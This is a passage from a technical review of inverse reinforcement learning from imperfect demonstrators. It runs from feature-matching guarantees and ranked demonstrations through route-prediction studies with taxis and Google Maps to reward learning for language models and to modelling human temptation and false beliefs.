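They also prove that no method given only features can improve on this rate, even if the demonstrator is optimal. Their worst case has a good state and a bad state, and even the best policy can spend only slightly more than half its time in the good one. Finding out which state she favours is then like working out which way a coin is slightly biased, so halving the error takes four times as much data, however skilled she is. If the method is also given her actions, and she always acts the same way in the same state, halving the error takes only about twice as much data.

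### The grid and the highway

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16, with one feature for each region. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of having a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moved at random instead. The demonstrator was a program that followed the optimal policy.

The learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations, although the theorem requires about 100,000 for 64 features and the same tolerances as before. It needed even fewer when it was given the regions that carried rewards in advance. A program that copied the demonstrator's action in squares she had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Two other programs learned a single rule of action for each region and never reached her level, because the best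 action varies within a region.

In the driving simulator, the car went at 25 metres a second, faster than all the other traffic. The driver could use any of three lanes or go off the road on either side. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Either Abbeel or Ng drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, they then inspected the list of policies the program had produced and chose one.

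| Style | Collisions: demonstrator | Collisions: learner | Right lane: demonstrator | Right lane: learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
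| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The first four columns of figures are feature expectations, scaled so that the values for the five positions across the road add up to 1. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward function to score the learner against, but by eye it reproduced every style. The match isn't exact, and the nasty learner hit cars somewhat more often than its teacher. One reason may be that these figures describe a single chosen policy, while the theorem's close match applies to the mixture.

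Abbeel and Ng warned that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, although these look sensible too. Collisions are bad for the nice driver, good for the nasty one and nearly irrelevant to the driver who ignores other cars. In the projection method, a weight is the difference between what the demonstrator did and what the learner's mixture does so far, and the max-margin weights point in the same direction. A positive weight therefore means that the learner should do more of something than it has so far. The published figures are consistent with this, since the weights on the five positions add up to zero in every style, as differences between two sets of shares must. For the middle-lane driver, the weight is −0.51 on the right lane and −0.28 on the left. She never entered either, so her driving gives no evidence that she dislikes the right lane more. The difference comes from which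 policies the program happened to have tried.

### A guarantee relative to the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her reward, "without necessarily succeeding". They suggested thinking of her policy as optimal but did not require it, and neither proof uses the near-optimality assumption. The theorems compare the learner with her, not with the best possible policy. In terms of the gap defined earlier,

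gap(learner) ≤ gap(demonstrator) + ε.

The guarantee holds for the woman who keeps leaving B by mistake, and the learner's gap is 1.78, the same as hers. Under Ng and Russell's strict condition, the observer would instead conclude that she doesn't care where she is.

The demonstrator must still be near-optimal for the learner to perform well, and not just similarly. Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator "but also almost as badly". They tested the projection method in a driving simulator with a demonstrator who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Both she and the learner had 2.23 collisions a second and left the road 8 times a second. For the same reason, if a person takes a detour to show a robot where something is, a robot that matches her feature expectations will copy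 the detour.

Near-optimality also matters for anyone who wants to read the weights as preferences. In the two-place example, the guess w = (−2.22, 2.22) correctly implied that the demonstrator prefers B. But this was luck. If the program's first policy had been to go to B and stay, the first guess would have been

w = (2.78, 2.22) − (1, 4) = (1.78, −1.78),

which implies that she prefers A. The final mixture would have been the same, and its value would still have matched hers. An optimal demonstrator rules out this kind of reversal. No mixture can earn more than she does under the true weights, so w*·(μ_E − μ̄) is never negative, and no guess can point against the true weights overall. If her gap is g, this quantity can fall as low as −g.

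Christiano concludes that the method can never outperform the demonstrator and will copy all her quirks, as far as the features can measure them. This is true of the mixture, but the list of policies may contain a better one, such as going to B and staying there. The designer has to know enough about the task to recognise it.

Christiano also points out that the method assumes the learner can match the demonstrator. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the program can't learn how. The loop may settle on a reward function that favours collecting stars, because that still distinguishes the person from the program. The program will then try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the person's score in some other way.

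### Knowing which features are good

Matching the demonstrator's averages can't separate her mistakes from her tastes. A learner that is to do better than she does needs some other information about what counts as better. Syed and Schapire's learner knows the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of a feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. They reversed the features that are bad, so that more of every feature is better, and posed the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixture ψ, and an opponent then chooses the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the learner look worst by comparison with the demonstrator:

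v* = max over ψ of [ min over w of ( w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ) ].

The number v* is the improvement over the demonstrator the learner can be sure of. It is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire's algorithm guarantees a value of at least V(π_E) + v* − ε.

If the learner in the two-place world knows that time in B is good and time in A is bad, it can go to B and stay. It then spends 1.78 more discounted minutes in B than the demonstrator does, and 1.78 fewer in A. The learner is better off by 1.78 whatever the relative importance of the two features, so v* = 1.78 and the learner's value is 4, the best possible.

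The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights of the features on which the learner is doing well compared with the demonstrator, so that those on which it is behind count for more in the next round. After many rounds it returns an equal mixture of all the policies found. With 64 features and the tolerances used above, the explicit bound is about 17,000 rounds, against 56,000 for Abbeel and Ng's method, though with 15 features the bound is no lower. The required number of demonstrations falls from 100,000 to 14,000. Syed and Schapire believed that this reduction in demonstrations came from a tighter proof that would also apply to the older method.

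In their simulator, the learner knew that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One demonstrator drove fast without caring about collisions and had 1.1 a second. The projection method learned to collide just as often, while the new method cut the rate to 0.5 a second at the same speed. Another demonstrator tried to hit cars. The new method learned from her to drive at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road, but it got the same results with no demonstrator, so her driving had no visible effect.

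Abbeel and Ng counted it as a success when their learner imitated a driver who wanted to hit cars, while Syed and Schapire counted it as a success when theirs did not. The difference comes entirely from what the designers told the program about each feature's sign, meaning whether the feature is good or bad. If the driver does enjoy collisions, the learner that avoids them has failed to do what she wants. When designers don't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise them to include both the feature and its negative. If they do this for every feature, v* becomes zero and the learner goes back to imitating.

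### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Knowing the signs helps only if someone has already chosen meaningful features. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, removed this requirement by asking for a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give a reward to each state, such as a few frames of a video game. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the network gives to two demonstrations, the model of the ranking is

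P(demonstration 2 ranks higher) = exp(r₂) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Training adjusts the network to make the actual ranking as probable as possible. A second program then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the inferred reward. T-REX infers this reward from whatever distinguishes the better demonstrations from the worse ones, and the program can then do more of that than any demonstrator did. The reward doesn't have to make any demonstration look optimal. A single ranked pair also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make the two demonstrations equally good.

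Brown and colleagues first took 12 demonstrations of each of eight Atari games from programs that were still learning to play, and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration had scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored nothing, against a best demonstration of 13,235. They then used recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score:

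| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The failures were in games that require navigating a maze and balancing several aims. Even where T-REX beats the demonstrator, it can remain far from optimal. In the worst set of demonstrations for a simulated running robot, the best run covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX learned from that set to cover 46.9, but a program trained on the true reward covered 199. With a four-legged robot, T-REX covered only 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6.

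T-REX can learn from poor play as long as someone can judge which games were better. Brown and colleagues tested this by paying online workers to compare videos of the programs' games. The workers' majority judgments agreed with the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, it scored almost nothing. In another test, on the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked a learning program's attempts by assuming that later ones were better. This worked about as well as the true ranking on most sets of demonstrations.

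### Recent methods

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use comparisons on a much larger scale. They trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The training program automatically ranks a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, a recording that fits the written instruction above one that doesn't, and a recording played forwards above one that partly runs backwards. In tests on real robots, policies trained with the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

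The extra information here is a written instruction for each recording and a label for the expert ones. The program still assumes a form of near-optimality when it scores the expert recordings, because it treats an expert as a quarter of the way to the goal after a quarter of the recording. A pause therefore counts as progress. Some operators had kept recording after finishing the task, so Liang and colleagues had to check samples from each data source to find where the task really ended.

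Sometimes a demonstrator is slow only because of the equipment. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, consider people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. Their demonstrations are near-optimal among the actions the joystick allows. A learner that ignores this restriction will infer a reward for slow, jerky movement.

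Li and colleagues' method instead rewards progress towards the final state of the demonstrations, whatever actions achieve it. A network learns to estimate how close each state is to the goal from how soon the demonstrator reached it. When the robot explores a new route between two states with confident estimates, the method fills in values for the states along the way. In a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns, but the learner could also move diagonally. Of the methods tested, only this one found the diagonal short cut. With this method, a real robot arm picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a program that copied the demonstrator's actions. The method needs a clear goal state, demonstrations that reach it and a chance for the robot to practise.

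*VOLT* (2026) also addresses slow demonstrations. A program marks the parts of the videos that a robot can safely perform faster. Removing some frames from those parts gives the robot a quicker example to learn from. The method depends on knowing that faster is better and in which parts of the task.

Other methods rely more on the learner's own experience. Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add a reward for curiosity, which leads the learner to explore states that the demonstrator never visited. Their program outperformed the demonstrators on Atari games and simulated robots, with fewer demonstrations than earlier work. A curiosity reward contains no information about what the demonstrator wants, so the method presumably depends on tasks where reaching new states tends to help. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot policy that starts from demonstrations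 of many tasks and then improves by reinforcement learning from its own attempts and people's corrections. Its designers supply a reward function for the second stage, so the robot isn't limited to what it could infer from the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues also tested their result that several poor demonstrators can make up for one another. They built a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the best ordinary route. Ranking the demonstrators would have helped little, because each was good at something different. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward, a gap that would be zero if the inference were perfect. The gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. For a standard method that assumes noisily optimal behaviour, it barely changed,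 from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators didn't use most of the shortcuts.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a small language model learning to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who could each use only one. With all five demonstrators, the inferred reward ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The noisy-optimality method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance. The extra information here is a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the learner's performance, which requires a separate way to measure that performance.

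## Noisily optimal models tested on recorded human behaviour

Kim and colleagues' method needs a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour, and nobody knows that limit for, say, a taxi driver crossing Pittsburgh. Researchers who work with recorded human behaviour usually assume noisy optimality instead and look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The largest tests use drivers' routes, because GPS records them cheaply and a road map supplies the states and actions.

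### When no useful reward fits every trip

Suppose 100 drivers travel between the same two places. Sixty take a 10-minute route, 30 take a 12-minute route and 10 take a 14-minute route, and travel time is the only feature in the reward function. If every driver chooses optimally, all three routes must have the same reward, so travel time must carry no penalty. But then a three-hour detour would be optimal too. If travel time does carry a penalty, the optimality assumption makes the 40 trips on the slower routes impossible.

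Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) say in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this failure is frequent, either because the demonstrator makes mistakes or because the model leaves out something the demonstrator responds to. For example, the ten drivers on the slowest route may have missed a turn, or they may like the view.

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching still works here, but more than one mixture of routes satisfies it. The average trip takes 11 minutes. A learner can match that by splitting its trips evenly between the two faster routes, or by taking the 10-minute route three times in four and the 14-minute route otherwise. Both mixtures have the same expected reward however heavily each minute is penalised, so the learner can use either. But they make very different predictions about the next driver, and Ziebart and colleagues point out that feature matching gives no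 way to choose between them.

### Bayesian IRL

One response is to stop looking for a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every possible reward function a probability and update it with each observed action. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the Q-values Q* of someone who acts optimally afterwards. If P(R) is the probability of a reward function R before any observations, its probability after observing actions a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on is

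P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σₐ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, a; R)) ],

where Π means that the terms for all the observations are multiplied together. (Ramachandran and Amir's printed formula treats the denominators as constant. They in fact change with R, and without them the formula would favour any reward function that gave more to every state.)

Suppose the woman in the kitchen gets a reward c of −1, 0 or 1 for a minute with coffee. The robot starts by giving each value a probability of one third, and it assumes that β is 1. It then sees her brew on two mornings and wait on a third.

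| Reward for coffee, c | Chance that she brews | Probability after 3 mornings | Probability after 30 mornings in the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 16% |
| 1 | 68% | 54% | 84% |

The single morning of waiting is now only evidence against her liking coffee, not proof that she is indifferent, and the evidence from the other mornings outweighs it.

To act on these probabilities, a robot can use the policy that is optimal for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the smallest expected loss. After three mornings the average value of c is about 0.53, so the robot should brew. Ramachandran and Amir also show that, when the demonstrator's complete policy is known and optimal, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward function for an observer who starts out believing that most rewards are close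 to zero. The penalty λ is therefore an assumption about the world, which an observer with better information can replace. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a starting belief that similar situations tend to have similar rewards.

With more than a few states, there are too many reward functions to list, so their program takes a random walk through them, spending more time on the probable ones, and averages the reward functions it visits. It computes a new optimal policy only when a step makes the old one suboptimal, which saves much computation.

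The formula allows the demonstrator to make mistakes but requires a policy that never changes. It therefore doesn't apply if the woman is experimenting with the machine, is still learning to use it, or starts to wait because she has seen the robot learn to brew.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The demonstrations came from two programs, one that had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Both are plausible kinds of imperfection, but the test provides no evidence about people.

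### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole routes. Of all the ways to spread probability over the routes so that the average features match the recorded ones, they choose the most even spread, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Their reason is that any other choice would favour some routes for reasons that the data don't contain. Write ζ for a route, f_ζ for its feature counts (such as minutes or left turns) and θ for the reward weights. The most even spread then always has the form

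P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all the routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7.

The remaining task is to find θ. The average log probability of the recorded routes is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), where f̃ is their average feature count. Its gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the recorded routes more probable, is

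f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ,

or the observed feature counts minus the ones the model expects. If drivers make fewer left turns than the model expects, the weight on left turns goes down. When the two counts agree, the gradient is zero and the search stops. On a road map, where each turn leads to a known place, the problem has no false peaks at which the search could get stuck.

In the three-route example, the only weight is the reward for a minute of driving. If the search starts at zero, each route has a probability of one third and the expected time is 12 minutes. The observed average is 11, so the gradient is −1 and the weight must fall. At −0.5 the expected time is 10.85 minutes and the gradient is +0.15, so the weight has fallen too far. The two averages agree at −0.417, where the model gives the routes probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. The drivers' actual shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, and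 a model with one weight can't match all three.

The figure of −0.417, like any estimate made without knowing β, combines how much drivers dislike a minute of driving with how consistently they choose. Ratios between weights don't have this problem, so if a left turn had a weight of −0.21, the observer could infer that a driver would accept about half a minute of extra driving to avoid one.

Because the feature counts match, the model also inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner earns as much as the demonstrators did.

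### Choosing a route or choosing each turn

Bayesian IRL applies the Boltzmann formula separately at every junction, so its predictions differ from those of Ziebart and colleagues' model. They illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. In Bayesian IRL, the driver chooses turn by turn and sees two equally good roads at the start, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

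With the weight of −0.417 from the example, the layout of the roads changes the turn-by-turn predictions as follows.

| Model and layout | 10-minute route | 12-minute route | 14-minute route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole routes, any layout | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| Turn by turn, the two slower routes share their first road | 69.7% | 21.1% | 9.2% |
| Turn by turn, the two faster routes share their first road | 58.7% | 25.5% | 15.9% |

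Each route takes the same time in every row, but the slowest route gains or loses more than a third of its traffic depending on where the roads divide. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect because the best route may not be the most probable one.

Their own model has the opposite weakness, because it counts nearly identical routes separately. If the 10-minute route ends at a small park that drivers can pass on the left or the right, the model counts two 10-minute routes. Their combined share rises from 61.6% to 76.3%, although few drivers would think of them as different. Transport economists have long known about this problem, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity models, lists several corrections for routes that share roads. Neither way of adding noise is right for every map, so the choice between them has to depend on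 how well each predicts real trips.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues made that comparison with position records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. The states were the more than 300,000 road segments on a map of Pittsburgh, with 900,000 possible moves between them.

A program matched the records to the map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stopped for long enough. Ziebart and colleagues then discarded roughly 30% of the trips because they were too short, went round in circles or had poor position data. They used a fifth of the rest to estimate the weights and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

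Each route had 22 feature counts. Most were the miles driven on each type of road, at each level of speed and on roads with different numbers of lanes. The others were how often the driver went straight, turned left or right, or made a hard left or hard right. All 25 drivers shared one set of weights, which applied to every time of day and destination. To save computing time, the maximum-entropy model considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

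Each method had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination. The simplest method picked the fastest route. Max-margin planning, the method closest to strict optimality, searched for weights that scored the recorded routes better than every alternative by a margin. The turn-by-turn model could predict either its most probable route or the route that scored best under its weights.

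| Method | Average share of the distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Max-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn by turn, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Turn by turn, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. On a typical trip, it gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did. Allowing for noise helped more than the choice of noise model. Replacing max-margin planning with the turn-by-turn model added about four percentage points to the last column, and switching to whole routes added two more.

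Even the best method missed a substantial part of the route on nearly half the trips. Some of those drivers may have chosen badly, and others may have had reasons that the 22 features don't measure. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a road that people avoid only during rush hour. With one set of weights for the whole day, a driver who sensibly avoids that road at 5 p.m. looks just as noisy as one who gets lost.

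### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same ideas to most of the world's roads, using a map with 200 million states. They estimated the rewards from 110 million trips and tested them on 10 million more, all from a two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

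The main obstacle was computing time, because the program must plan routes again after every change to the weights. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and simplified the map by merging segments where a driver has no choice. They also looked for a behavioural model that needed less computation. If drivers always take the best route, an ordinary shortest-path search finds it quickly. Maximum entropy copes better with noisy data but is slow because it requires a sum over every possible route.

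Receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP) treats drivers as noisy for the next H road segments and assumes that they take the best route from there to the destination. With H = 0 it treats drivers as exactly optimal, as in max-margin planning. With H = 1 it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum entropy IRL. The best setting was H = 10. Barnes (2023) reports in a company blog post, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, that RHIP was more accurate than maximum entropy IRL and 70% faster.

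Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole recorded route. The fastest route was correct for 40.3% of car trips, and a version with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads for 42.7%. The learned rewards gave these results:

| Behavioural model | Weighted sum of features | Separate adjustment for each road segment | Neural network plus adjustments |
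|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin planning | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

With a simple reward function, the strict model did slightly worse than the hand-tuned penalties, and allowing for noise added about three points. That gain shrank to less than one point when every road segment had its own adjustment. A flexible reward function can apparently account for much of what a better model of behaviour would explain. This is convenient for prediction, but it is a reason to doubt that the rewards represent people's preferences.

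Barnes and colleagues suggest that RHIP did best because people weigh many nearby options and plan the rest only roughly. The evidence for this is weak. RHIP's lead over maximum entropy was 0.23 percentage points for cars, with a p-value of 0.051. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, its lead over the next-best method was 0.18 points, with a p-value of 0.122. Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

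The gain over the hand-tuned system is much clearer. Worldwide, the share of car trips predicted exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. For two-wheelers, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of about 24%. Google described both as global results, although the two-wheeler figure comes from only the nine test areas.

Google's servers calculate the reward for every road segment in advance. When someone asks for directions, Google Maps can find the route with the highest total reward using a fast search, without the noise model. Barnes wrote in September 2023 that the model had improved routes in live experiments with users, but gave no figures. In August 2026 Tran and colleagues still classed the work as emerging evidence, partly because outsiders can't check Google's data.

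### What a matching route says about preferences

Google's program learned a large positive reward for a road segment in Nottingham. The map data marked the road as private because it has a gate, so Google Maps had been sending drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers were using the road without trouble. In Spokane, the program learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Both corrections improve the directions, but they compensate for errors in the map rather than reflect what drivers prefer, and they would become wrong if someone fixed the map.

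Neither study had a true reward function to compare with the inferred one. Ramachandran and Amir could measure their error because they had made up the rewards. With real drivers, researchers can measure only how well the inferred rewards predict other trips. Tran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a commuter who avoids a toll road. The commuter may want to save money or have to reach a school by a deadline, or may have no access to a vehicle or not know about the road. A gap in the position data or congestion caused by other travellers could also explain the record. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the record whichever of the six explanations is true.

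The trips in Google's data came from people who were using its navigation. When drivers follow the app's directions, their routes reflect the app's old reward function as well as their own. Tran and colleagues therefore warn that the routes may not show what the population prefers.

Both groups also cleaned their data in ways that favour near-optimality. Ziebart and colleagues removed trips that went round in circles, and Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops and unusually long ones. This is reasonable, since a loop may be a taxi looking for a fare. But the remaining trips already looked purposeful, so the results can't show how often people stray far from their best route. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after this cleaning, their program will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

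Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a better test than predicting it in familiar ones. Tran and colleagues describe a study of Shanghai taxis in which the inferred rewards predicted routes to destinations missing from the training data. This is evidence that the model had not merely memorised routes, but the city and its traffic stayed the same. When Barnes and colleagues applied the rewards from one region to another, accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, although local map errors or traffic could have the same effect. The most informative test would be to predict behaviour after a real change, such as a new toll or a closed bridge. Tran and colleagues find little evidence from such tests.

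These data also don't include collaboration, since none of the drivers had much reason to take a worse route to teach a program. The success of noisy models on the road therefore doesn't show how people behave when they know a machine is learning from them.

### Learning rewards from written answers

Several groups have also applied IRL to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this work. The user's question is the state, and the complete answer is the action. Developers usually train a model to copy example answers word by word, which produces no reward function. With an inferred reward function, they can also train the model on its own answers.

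The standard assumption is again a form of noisy optimality. In *Escaping the Verifier*, the probability that a near-optimal writer gives answer a to question q is

π(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) exp(r(a, q)/τ) / Z(q).

Here π_ref is an existing language model, r is the reward, Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and τ sets how close the writer stays to the existing model. The gradient has the same form as in maximum-entropy IRL, with the experts' answers in place of the observed routes and the model's own answers in place of the expected routes.

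Rearranging the formula shows that the reward r equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the writer's probability of giving that answer and the existing model's, plus a constant for each question. Anything the writers do more often than the model therefore counts as good, including their mistakes and mannerisms.

*Escaping the Verifier* compares this approach with other ways of training on the same examples without an answer checker. With a small model, it raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. A larger model gained 8.2 points on general mathematics problems. For poetry, which has no correct answer, GPT-5 compared the model's poems with the experts' poems, and the model won 19.1 percentage points more often than with the next-best method. Unlike the driving studies, the puzzle and the mathematics problems have an independent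 measure of success. On the puzzle, the method did almost as well as training with an answer checker.

The method assumes that the expert's answer is never the worse one. A critic sees one answer from the expert and one from the model, and earns its full reward only for identifying the expert's, even if the model's is better. The paper suggests using highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange as expert examples, so in practice readers' votes would have to serve as the measure of quality.

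In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the examples come from an "expert-level" source that produces high-quality text. They prove that the error in their estimate of how well a reward function explains the source shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The proof holds whatever the source's quality, so a million mediocre answers would give an accurate picture of mediocre writing. In tests on summaries and chat, ChatGPT judged their method better than simple copying.

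In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell expert answers from a model's own, using eight features that included length, topics and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer earned a higher reward the more it looked like an expert's. They trained a small model to write for adults and for children, with a separate reward for each audience. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model.

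| Training | Wins with 500 examples | Wins with 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the examples | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Inferred reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Copying, then the inferred reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

These figures leave out ties. The inferred reward did better than copying with few examples and worse with many. With 4,000 examples, the combination was clearly the best. After the copying stage, Wiliński and colleagues also tried rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, without learning from the examples how much each feature should count. The share of wins fell to 73.8%, so the examples contained useful information about how to weigh the features.

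GPT-5.1 wrote the expert answers for this comparison and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote those for a second dataset, so despite the title, no human wrote either set. The results show that a small model can learn from a stronger one through an inferred reward. They don't test whether the same assumption of near-optimal writing fits people, who get tired, make mistakes and disagree about what a good answer is.

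## What is proved about inference from people who are not near-optimal

Noisily optimal models treat every departure from the best action as random error, which an observer can overcome with more data because it tends to average out. Many human errors don't average out, because people repeat them whenever they are in the same situation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what the person values.

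### Temptation and false beliefs

An ordinary discount factor shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay, so a person who prefers the larger of two future rewards doesn't change her mind as they get closer, though real people often do. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so she would rather take $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

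Their main example is a small town with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Suppose that a donut gives a reward of 10 at once and −8 a step later, when regret sets in, while a meal at the café gives 10 and no regret. With k = 1, the options look like this:

| Option | Total reward | Worth at the start | Worth at the door of the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First donut shop, 2 steps away | 2 | 1.33 | – |
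| Second donut shop, 3 steps away | 2 | 0.90 | 6.00 |
| Café, 5 steps away, past the second donut shop | 10 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Café by a detour, 6 steps away | 10 | 1.43 | – |

Alice sets out for the café by the direct route. When she reaches the second donut shop, a donut is now worth more to her than the café, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but predicts her own behaviour correctly. She knows that the direct route would end in a donut, which is worth only 0.90 to her at the start, so she takes the detour.

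An observer who assumes near-optimality can explain Alice's walk only as the result of a great deal of noise. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the first shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The error becomes worse when the observer sees several walks. In one test, the same person ate donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as a random mistake. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for temptation, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

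Fifty people also saw the three walks, and 27 of them (54%) inferred that she prefers the café, which is too close to an even split to distinguish from one. The result still suggests that many people don't simply count visits. In another test, 120 people who already knew that the walker liked the café rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

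A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer in a similar way. Suppose Beth's detour goes past the noodle shop, which is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will rule out this explanation and conclude that she prefers the café. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walks without telling them what the walker knew or liked, they cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Evans and colleagues' model ranked the same three explanations highest.

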